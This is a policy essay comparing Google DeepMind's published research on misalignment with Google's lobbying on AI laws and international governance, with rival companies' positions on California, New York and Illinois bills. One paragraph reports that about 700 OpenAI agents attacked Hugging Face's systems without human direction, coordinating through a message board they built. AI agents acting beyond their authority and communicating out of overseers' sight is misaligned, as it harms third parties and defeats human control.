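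- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for technical safety work. Its precedent is CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries fund jointly.

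Only the governance organization would deal with rules, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about its powers. They said monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centers, but they didn't choose between the two. To make countries join, they considered having members refuse to import AI from any country the organization hadn't certified, much as countries close their airspace to flights from places without certification from the UN's aviation agency.

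Ho and colleagues thanked Kent Walker, Google's most senior policy official, and others for discussion and input. Walker therefore knew of these ideas well before Google wrote to the White House in 2025, though the thanks don't show that he agreed with them.

Hassabis has mostly argued for international bodies by comparing them to existing ones. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He wanted bodies modeled on the IPCC and CERN (also reported in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*). He thought an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might one day audit AI systems. By February 2025 he wanted a CERN for AGI, an agency like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a UN-like body through which many countries would decide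 how to use the technology.

At a summit in Paris that same month, Hassabis said that AI rules work only when most nations agree to them. "But it has to be international," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), though he had no specific plan for reaching such an agreement.

He was still making the case in 2026. At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he answered, and again raised the idea of an international CERN. In February he told the BBC that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to Capital Business' *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss* (2026). In June he told the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that the world needed a US-led standards body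 that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Axios' *New global order* (2026) published the remarks.

Google's policy staff asked for less than binding international rules. In May 2023 Walker proposed that leading AI companies form a global forum, and he called for countries to align their policies to avoid fragmented rules. A year later Google joined other developers in making voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Its cloud division has obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard for managing AI systems that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In March 2025 Google suggested "home government" testing to the White House.

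| Date | Who | Request | Binding duties on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Walker | A forum of leading companies; aligned national policies | No. Voluntary and uniform |
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Four international bodies | Possibly, through one of the four |
| October 2023 | Hassabis | Bodies like the IPCC and CERN, perhaps one day the IAEA | Only if the last of these came about |
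| February 2025 | Hassabis | Bodies like CERN, the IAEA and the UN | Monitoring suggests so, but he specified no penalties |
| March 2025 | Google's policy staff | Tests by a developer's own government, which other countries would accept | No. Voluntary and uniform |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | A US-led standards body working with other democracies | Unclear. He spoke of standards, without duties or penalties |

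None of these requests was for a treaty with duties, penalties and a date. Hassabis's answer at Davos also committed Google to very little, because he would support a pause only if all of its competitors did.

Google's proposal that its home government test its models fits badly with the explanation that it is leaving binding rules to international bodies. A company that wanted international authority over AI would let an international body examine its models instead. The proposal resembles civil aviation, where countries accept each other's aircraft certificates, but a treaty sets minimum standards for those certificates. Google asked for mutual acceptance without proposing a binding minimum.

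### Would a national rule only move development abroad?

A sincere company could still believe that national rules do no good. If one country makes AI development slow or expensive, developers elsewhere carry on, and the harm can cross the border. Ho and colleagues made part of this argument. They thought national regulation might fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people use AI products across borders and accidents and misuse have effects abroad. Hassabis told Axios in Paris that without international rules "you'll get nations competing".

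The argument is stronger the more a rule slows developers down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of foreign ones, and tests required by US law delay the release of every new model by nine months. The most capable model on the market would then come from a country without the law. If the delay were one month, American companies would keep most of their lead, and the tests would cover the most capable models in the world. A duty to report incidents would not delay releases, so it would give developers little reason to leave.

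Developers also can't move as easily as the argument assumes. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and its chip supply chain. A law can also apply to the sale of a model, wherever the company trained it. The EU's AI Act works this way, so Google wouldn't escape it by moving researchers from Europe to California. The argument is more convincing for a small country with neither a large market nor an important laboratory, because such a country has less power.

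A more basic difficulty is that international rules usually depend on national ones. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the UN's aviation agency. Both check whether countries have adopted suitable regulations, and such bodies sometimes check enforcement too. An international AI standard would probably also need national regulators, so anyone who wanted one would have a reason to support a good national law now and press other countries to copy it.

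Ho and colleagues also observed that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness. They expected competitive pressure to discourage governments from regulating adequately, and saw this as a reason for international agreements. Walker used a competitiveness argument when he criticized the draft EU code in 2025. Someone who sincerely wanted international rules could make the same argument, but would probably also work for an agreement that would relieve the pressure.

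### How companies and governments choose a venue

A less charitable reading is that a company sends the problem to international bodies because agreement is least likely there. Scholars have studied this kind of choice mainly in disputes over patents and copyright.

In *Global Business Regulation* (2000), John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos describe forum shifting, in which a powerful government moves an issue from one organization to another, leaves an organization it dislikes, or pursues the same goal in several at once. In the 1980s the United States shifted negotiations on intellectual property from a UN agency, where developing countries had the votes to block its proposals, to trade talks, where it could bargain with access to its market. American companies such as Pfizer and IBM had campaigned for the move. The talks produced the 1994 TRIPS agreement, a binding treaty that countries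 can enforce through trade sanctions.

Weaker parties can use the same method. Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes how developing countries and their allies responded to TRIPS by taking their objections to bodies working on public health, biodiversity and human rights, where they expected more sympathy.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) applied these ideas to AI, noting that a government can placate its constituents by shifting an issue to a powerless forum. Leading AI companies had sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are voluntary, but seemed to give UN efforts less priority. The paper described the situation in 2020 and did not single out Google.

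Companies can now choose among many venues. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a count of more than a hundred institutions involved in governing AI, with no hierarchy among them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that self-interested parties in such a system tend to look for the venue that suits them best.

The patent case doesn't fully support the suspicious reading of Google, because the companies in that case wanted a venue that could produce a stricter rule. But it does show that companies press Washington to negotiate a binding global rule when they want one. Google had a good opportunity to do this in March 2025, when the White House asked what Google wanted from AI policy. Hassabis had described an agency like the IAEA one month earlier, but Google proposed testing by home governments instead of asking the government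 to help create such an agency.

If Google favors international bodies because it expects talks there to fail, that isn't a separate motive. A company that chooses a venue for that reason wants no binding rule at all, most obviously because rules cost money. This is the commercial explanation with a tactic added, and it predicts the same conduct. A company might conceivably use a slow venue to protect immature science from a bad law, but then its motive would be the one in the research explanation. Only a sincere belief in international rules would lead to different conduct, because Google should then welcome a binding cross-border rule when one is on offer.

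### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. It opened the treaty for signature that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed at once. Countries outside Europe can join. The treaty commits governments to making sure that activities involving AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

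The treaty's rules are much looser for private companies than for public authorities. Its obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The treaty also exempts most research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, so it largely doesn't cover the stage at which misalignment arises. It sets no fines for companies.

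Supporting this treaty would have been only weak evidence that Google wanted international rules, because a government could comply with it without placing any new duty on Google. Supporting direct coverage of companies, which was in dispute, would have been stronger evidence. A company that wanted international rules had reason to want direct coverage, since it would have applied to competitors in every country that joined.

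There is much less documentation of what Google sought from the treaty's negotiators than of its lobbying over the AI Act, and the company isn't known to have campaigned for the stricter option. This is only weak evidence against the international explanation, because the treaty grew out of human rights concerns such as discrimination and surveillance. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI might reasonably have looked elsewhere for binding rules.

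### The AI Act as a cross-border rule

The AI Act is a better test because it binds companies directly in 27 countries. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Google tried to narrow the EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT's release. Its best-documented objections were about the burden on model makers, the difficulty of complying and the disclosure of copyrighted material. A company that wanted to leave binding rules to international bodies would have raised different objections, for example that Europe should wait for a wider agreement, or that the Act should give way to an international standard once one existed.

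Google's defenders could reply that the company opposed the Act because it covers only one region and Google wanted global rules. The Act doesn't apply to a Chinese developer that sells only in China, and Hassabis believes that rules work only when most nations accept them.

The reply has some merit, but Ho and colleagues took a broader view of what counts as international. Their survey of existing international efforts mentioned both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, which was still under negotiation. They also wrote that small groups of countries might have to deal with urgent risks first, because broad membership slows standard setting. They worried that such a group could find it harder to enlist other countries later. Google could have raised that objection in Brussels and asked for a way to bring other countries in. Instead, it asked for a narrower law, and exempting more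 models would not have fixed the Act if its fault was that it covered too few countries.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the reply weakens the evidence. Suppose the probability that a company would fight the duties on model makers is 0.8 if its motives are commercial and 0.2 if it sincerely wants international bodies to set binding rules. Google's conduct then favors the commercial explanation over the international one by 4 to 1. A reader who accepts the reply might raise the second figure to 0.4, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. Google's conduct would favor neither explanation only if both kinds of company were equally likely to fight the law.

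### The US government and global governance

Since 2025, the US government has made waiting for international rules much harder to defend. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement on AI safety, although critics had already complained that it lacked enforceable commitments. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Kroet reported.

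American policy was somewhat less absolute than that sentence. The United States signed the summit's declaration, which Brookings found noteworthy because it had refused to sign the one in Paris. In the same speech, Kratsios said that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were necessary and that the administration was working with Congress on a national one. But *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the declaration as non-binding, so the United States could sign it and still reject global rules.

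A treaty on frontier models could achieve little without the United States, which is home to Google and several of its main competitors. A company that deferred to international bodies in 2023 could perhaps expect results within a few years, but by February 2026 deferring meant postponing binding rules until the US government came to support them.

Hassabis understood that international agreement would be difficult. In Paris he had compared the problem to climate change and said that the apparent decline in cooperation "doesn't bode well". In April 2026 he again called for more international coordination but said this was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today", according to Fortune (2026). One would expect someone who holds this view and fears severe harm within a few years to look for a second-best solution. A national law was the obvious candidate, since the administration was willing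 to discuss one. Yet in 2025, Google's policy staff had asked the same administration to displace state laws and rely on voluntary evaluations.

In June 2026 Washington became more interested in international standards, provided it led the effort. On 2 June the White House published an executive order that addressed the security risks of the most advanced models but imposed no mandatory rules on their developers, according to Scott's *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (2026). The administration also placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June, President Trump and his officials talked with other leaders and the heads of AI companies about a US-led effort to coordinate global standards.

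At a closed lunch, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US-led AI coalition, according to CNBC's anonymous sources (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* (Hindustan Times) gives the same account. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that regulation had become imperative. He also criticized American limits on foreigners' use of some advanced models, according to *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* (Financial Express). The lunch produced no binding commitments.

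In Évian, Hassabis asked for the United States to lead and other democracies to cooperate. This was narrower than what he had wanted in Paris 16 months earlier, which required most nations to agree. A sincere internationalist might well have made this change, because Washington was more likely to accept it. But it also brought Hassabis closer to the position of Google's policy staff, who had long preferred that the company answer mainly to its home government. His words at the summit were consistent with either motive.

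The change also weakened Hassabis's argument for international rules. When he set out a US-led plan in July, ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American standards body. China wants to write the rules itself, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* treats the new organization of that name as an extension of that ambition. In Paris, Hassabis had said he wanted international rules because of competition between nations, which would remain if China ignored the US-led body.

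## Could the gap have no single motive behind it, or be no gap at all?

The commercial, research and international explanations all depend on Google having a reason to keep misalignment out of its requests to American lawmakers. Two simpler explanations involve no such reason. One is that there is no gap, because the researchers and the policy staff were answering different questions. The other is that the two departments each did their own job, and nobody decided what lawmakers should hear about misalignment.

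### Is there a gap?

Google DeepMind's research and Google's lobbying may differ because they answered different questions. Shah and colleagues asked how a developer can prevent severe harm, and they left wider questions of governance out of their paper. Google was answering the White House, which had asked what should go into a plan for American AI. Similarly, if a drug company's toxicologists published a paper on liver damage in the same month that its lobbyists wrote to Congress about patents, nobody would expect the letter to discuss liver damage.

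Google hasn't hidden the risk either. Anyone in Congress can read the paper and the Frontier Safety Framework, and Legg said openly that governments should regulate AGI. In its 2026 update on responsible AI, Google wrote that it focused particularly on "agentic and frontier risks", meaning risks from AI systems that act on their own and from the most capable models. Google probably wouldn't publish so much about misalignment if it wanted to keep lawmakers ignorant of it.

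This is a good answer to anyone who accuses Google of contradicting itself, but it doesn't fully explain the omission. The comparison with the drug company works only when the lobbyists are writing about patents. If Congress were considering a bill on drug safety, a letter that discussed several side effects and left out liver damage would look odd. Part of Google's submission to the White House was like that letter, because it discussed the dangers of AI but named only misuse. Misalignment was even more directly relevant to SB 1047, which covered it.

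The five documents that omit misalignment are weaker evidence than they seem, because all five omissions may reflect a single choice. A policy team that once decided to talk to American officials about innovation and national security would leave misalignment out of everything it wrote afterwards.

The no-gap account makes a testable prediction. If Google's silence isn't a sign of opposition, the company should have no special objection to a clause that deals with misalignment. Suppose Google had asked the sponsor of SB 1047 to keep the bill's duty to report safety incidents but drop autonomous behavior from the list of incidents. Reporting one more kind of incident adds little burden, so the request would have shown that Google specifically wanted to keep misalignment out of the law, which would refute the no-gap account.

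Google is not known to have made such a request. The closest example is the business coalition's letter to Newsom, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024). The coalition objected to kill switches, which matter most when a model has stopped doing what its developer wants. But it also called the bill's "know your customer" requirements, which are a safeguard against malicious customers, "industry-killing". The coalition therefore seems to dislike the burden of safeguards, whichever danger they are meant to reduce. In any case, Google didn't write the letter. The no-gap account has not been refuted so far, but mainly because little of what Google says to legislators in private becomes public.

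### The employees who backed SB 1047

Some DeepMind staff disagreed with Google about the bill. On 9 September 2024, Axios reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had signed the statement of support. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the number as 113 and cites a San Francisco Standard count that found 37 signatories working at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

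An employee who publicly contradicts an employer over a pending bill takes a risk, and some people signed anonymously. The signatures are therefore better evidence of sincere belief than an executive's remark in an interview. But they are poor evidence of what DeepMind wanted as an institution, because the 19 signers were a tiny part of the laboratory and signed as individuals. The bill also changed over the summer. Alice Friend's June 2024 letter concerned an earlier version, and Tech.co notes that Anthropic's chief executive welcomed the later changes. Google still opposed the bill in September, so the amendments had not removed the disagreement.

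The statement's examples of severe risk make it harder to read bad faith into Google's omission. It gave two, wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both are misuse. Yet one of the signatories was Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning AI systems more capable than humans. He surely didn't think misalignment unimportant or want to save AI companies money. He and the others probably chose examples that a governor would easily understand.

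Google's policy staff may have made the same choice for the same reason. If even committed supporters of regulation write to politicians about weapons and hackers, leaving misalignment out of a text for politicians is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it first appears. The parallel is imperfect because the employees wrote a brief statement, while Google had plenty of room to discuss misalignment. The employees were also asking for a law that covered misalignment, regardless of which examples they gave.

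### Two departments

The second account explains the gap by how large companies work. Safety researchers succeed by finding unsolved problems, and lobbyists by stopping bills that would hurt the company. They write for different readers and answer to different managers. Their documents may look like a strategy to outsiders, although nobody planned one.

The race claim cannot explain why Google's requests to lawmakers changed little between 2020 and 2025 while its research on misalignment changed a great deal. A policy department that reuses its old arguments would produce this pattern even if no one had weighed the new research and rejected it.

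But the two departments were never as separate as the account requires. DeepMind has had its own policy staff, and Lawfare's *Owen Larter* lists Larter as its head of policy and public affairs. Stanford's *Tom Lue* says that Lue, a DeepMind vice president and its former general counsel, oversees the teams for legal affairs, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance. Lue's job therefore included knowing both what the safety staff feared and what the policy staff wanted. The safety staff's concerns also reached Google's central lobbying division, since Walker and Friend contributed to the version of the Frontier Safety Framework that introduced thresholds for deceptive alignment.

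According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the laboratory also has a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates its research and projects. The council's chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Reviewing DeepMind's work is different from checking whether Google's lobbying reflected DeepMind's findings, so a gap could open without anyone intending it.

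Separate departments may explain how the gap began, but they can hardly explain why it lasted for years. People who knew the research read or wrote the policy documents and the omission remained, so by 2025 leaving it in place was close to a decision.

The two-departments account also doesn't explain who gave the departments their tasks, or why. If Google's management tells its lobbyists to keep legal duties light and leaves its researchers free to describe dangers, then the gap results from management's instructions. Management's reason might be money, in which case the commercial explanation is still right, though indirectly. Or management might have told the lobbyists to wait until the science matured. The two-departments account is an alternative to these explanations only if management didn't give the matter much thought.

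A dispute over defense work shows that employees' objections can reach Google's leaders without changing policy. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement with the Pentagon. He had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, but Google kept the agreement. The employees were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the episode is not direct evidence about misalignment. Still, it weakens the case that more communication between the two sides would bring Google's positions closer to its researchers' views.

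### The 2026 reorganization

In August 2026 Google began to change how DeepMind is separated from the rest of the company. On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

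Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the parent company was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a small step in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

The change could narrow the gap or widen it. Hassabis was the most senior person at Google who both ran AI research and called publicly for rules. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees from Pichai and Hassabis, says Hassabis has handed over his operational duties and will now work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". He may therefore have more time to influence what Google asks of governments, including on the testing body he proposed in July. But Kavukcuoglu now manages the people who study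 the risks, and he also has to deliver Gemini. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission of building AI responsibly "does not change", that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that the laboratory had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

A change later that month bears more directly on the two-departments account. Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that lobbies. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganization to early September.

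The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's report, says team members feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

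Google denied that the move would harm its safety work. It said many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* adds that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, but it is an unsigned summary and so a weak source.

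Google had made the opposite argument in April 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He sent other responsibility teams to the company's central Trust and Safety team, which was investing more in testing. It's unclear how many of the people who moved into DeepMind in 2024 were among the 90 who left it in 2026. But if closeness to the developers was a good reason for the first move, the staff's objection to the second was reasonable. Google's statement doesn't address it, because access to computers helps testers run tests but doesn't keep them informed of the developers' latest changes.

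The same unsigned summary is the only available account of which safety teams remained in DeepMind. It lists the teams working on model behavior, privacy and security. Misalignment research would fit most naturally under model behavior, and neither of the responsibility team's two reported tasks is alignment research. The alignment researchers therefore probably stayed, but Google has not published a list.

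### What the transfer can show

The transfer is a rough natural experiment. If distance between departments caused the gap, Google's policy documents should start to draw on the risk research, because the researchers now work alongside the lobbyists. The research itself might shrink if the cause was self-interest, since researchers who publish unwelcome findings now report to the division that has to defend the company.

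Both predictions have problems. The team that moved works largely on weapons risks, which Google was already willing to discuss with governments. Its expertise could add detail about biological weapons to Google's submissions without adding anything about misalignment. That outcome wouldn't refute the two-departments account, because the alignment researchers would be no closer to the lobbyists than they were in 2025.

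Google's policy staff might also take up misalignment for a reason unrelated to the move. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the computer systems of the technology company Hugging Face, although no human had directed them to. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that the agents communicated through a message board they had made themselves. After such an incident, lawmakers would probably ask every large AI company about systems that act against their developers' intentions. If Google made a submission on the subject in late 2026, it might simply be answering those questions.

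A decline in published research would be ambiguous too. The staff predicted that losing contact with the Gemini developers would make their work worse, and this could happen even if nobody in global affairs blocked a paper. Researchers unhappy with the move might resign, which would have the same effect. The decline would point to self-interest only if it were concentrated in research that exposes the company to legal risk. For example, the team might keep publishing tests that show Gemini refusing to help with weapons but stop publishing studies of psychological harm to users, which could help people sue Google. Losing access to the developers would more likely weaken both kinds of work.

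The teams that stayed in DeepMind offer a comparison. If the transferred team published half as many papers in the year after the move, while the alignment researchers, who stayed, published as many as before, the move would be the likely cause. If both groups published half as many, the cause would have to be something that affected the whole laboratory, such as departures, pressure to finish Gemini, or the stricter publication rules reported in 2025.

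It is too early to apply any of these tests, about a month after the transfer. Research takes months to publish, so papers that appear this autumn will mostly describe work the team did inside DeepMind. For now, we can see that Google moved the team to its lobbying division and refused to let worried staff stay behind. A company that wanted to control the research might do this, but so might one that wanted its lobbyists to learn from the research and the team to stay together, so Google's choice is weak evidence of its motive.

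The next version of the Frontier Safety Framework may give an earlier indication than the research papers. Google DeepMind revises the framework often, and its thresholds for biological and other weapons depend on the kind of testing this team does. If the next version says less about how Google tests for those dangers, or drops the aim of informing governments about them, the staff's fears will look better founded. If it names the people who can block a release and includes the responsibility team in that decision, Google's assurance will be more credible.

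## Do Google's rivals, in the same race, lobby the same way?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compete with Google to build the most capable AI models, but the four companies don't all ask lawmakers for the same things. Anthropic has supported laws that Google opposed or kept quiet about, and OpenAI has changed sides. If rivalry alone determined what AI companies ask for, their positions should be much more alike.

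These companies also differ in their products, customers and legal troubles, so they might lobby differently even if they agreed about the dangers of AI.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for amendments, then found that benefits likely outweighed costs | Opposed | Wrote of its concerns | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Reports conflict | Reportedly did not oppose it in public | No public position on record |
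| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Poorly documented | Spoke well of it afterwards | Poorly documented | No public position on record |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | None known | None known |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Reportedly backed | Reportedly backed | None known | None known |

There is no comparable record for Microsoft.

### The letters on SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about SB 1047, the California safety bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says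 California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving state agencies authority over weapons risks. But his complaint was about who should regulate, and he didn't claim that the bill required anything technically impossible.

Anthropic declined to support an earlier version of the bill but proposed amendments, many of which lawmakers adopted. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain (Anthropic (2024)). He still worried that the audits might miss the main safety questions and that the state's attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred.

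Amodei accepted the main premise of the research explanation, that AI safety is a young field whose methods are still being worked out. He agreed that this was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. But he thought a law could push companies to invest in the science by requiring them to have a safety plan while letting them decide what goes in it. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. So a company can consider the science immature and still think a binding rule would do more good than harm.

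Amodei wrote about catastrophic misuse and Kwon about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither mentioned misalignment. Anthropic was more favorable to the bill than the other developers, so its omission makes Google's look less suspicious. In 2024, AI companies on both sides seem to have normally left misalignment out of their letters to politicians.

Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, and Google also sent him a letter of concern, according to Nidumolu.

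### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred a federal law, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI among the bill's opponents. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), states instead that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. The two accounts could both be right if OpenAI argued for a national law without formally opposing the bill. OpenAI did not support the bill in either account.

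The rivals' individual positions on New York's RAISE Act are harder to trace. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the act lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, but doesn't name the companies responsible.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois kept an audit requirement in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, after the state's House had passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Most of the law's duties resemble those in California's SB 53, but from 2028 large developers must also pay an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier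 AI Safety Law* (2026)). Akerman estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

This audit is a good test of motive because it costs money and may embarrass a company, but doesn't require anyone to measure alignment. The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its own safety framework. NetChoice (2026) testified that compliance would be impossible because frontier AI had no recognized auditing standards or certified auditors, and companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. The shortage of auditors is a real problem, but companies have until 2028 to solve it. It is a more serious problem that an auditor can't check a vague promise, such as a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts.

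OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support of the Illinois bill, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the country should eventually have national standards. Until Congress acted, she said, the laws in California, New York and Illinois were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach" (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's Kwon had opposed SB 1047 because it was a state law.

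OpenAI endorsed SB 315 but not SB 53, even though SB 315 is stricter, so its change of position can't be explained by the bills becoming milder. It may have come to take the danger more seriously. It may also have noticed that a third law modeled on the first two would require little new from it beyond the audit, and that similar state laws would prevent the patchwork of rules it had feared. Anintent, a weak source because it is a blog citing another website, reports that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm. If this is true, OpenAI was more willing to accept audits than lawsuits, which would be a commercial preference.

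The California and New York laws already applied to Google, so it faced a similar calculation over SB 315, but it has no known position on the bill. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to the report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google as a partner, wrote a letter opposing the bill (Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a copy of a WIRED report), but that doesn't establish what Google itself wanted.

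In its June 2026 policy plan, Google wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it didn't name any laws. The description fits SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so Google may have supported one or both in private. But a company risks very little by saying it supported a law that has already passed. Google's description also omits audits, the main requirement Illinois added.

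### California's voluntary standards

California took up AI audits again in 2026 with two bills that could take effect only if both did. SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary standards for assessing AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, who must meet standards of ethics and financial independence, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

Newsom signed both bills. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* included statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company championed SB 813 early on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists no AI developer as a supporter or opponent as of 1 July. Because the standards are voluntary, the two companies could support them without being bound by them.

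The trade associations' objections are more revealing. In a letter on AB 1405, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards. TechNet also opposed SB 813, which would create a body to write such standards, arguing that it would add to the patchwork of state rules. The Business Software Alliance (2026) was still opposing SB 813 in late August. A group mainly concerned about the lack of standards should have welcomed a body to write them, or at least proposed a better one. TechNet's conduct fits the commercial explanation, but Google has no known position on either bill.

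### The federal plans of summer 2026

Within about five weeks, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, each published a plan for regulating frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model's release. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length from the essay in which he proposes this.

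Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies would have to comply to get access to frontier models and markets. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body whose tests would be voluntary at first. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan.

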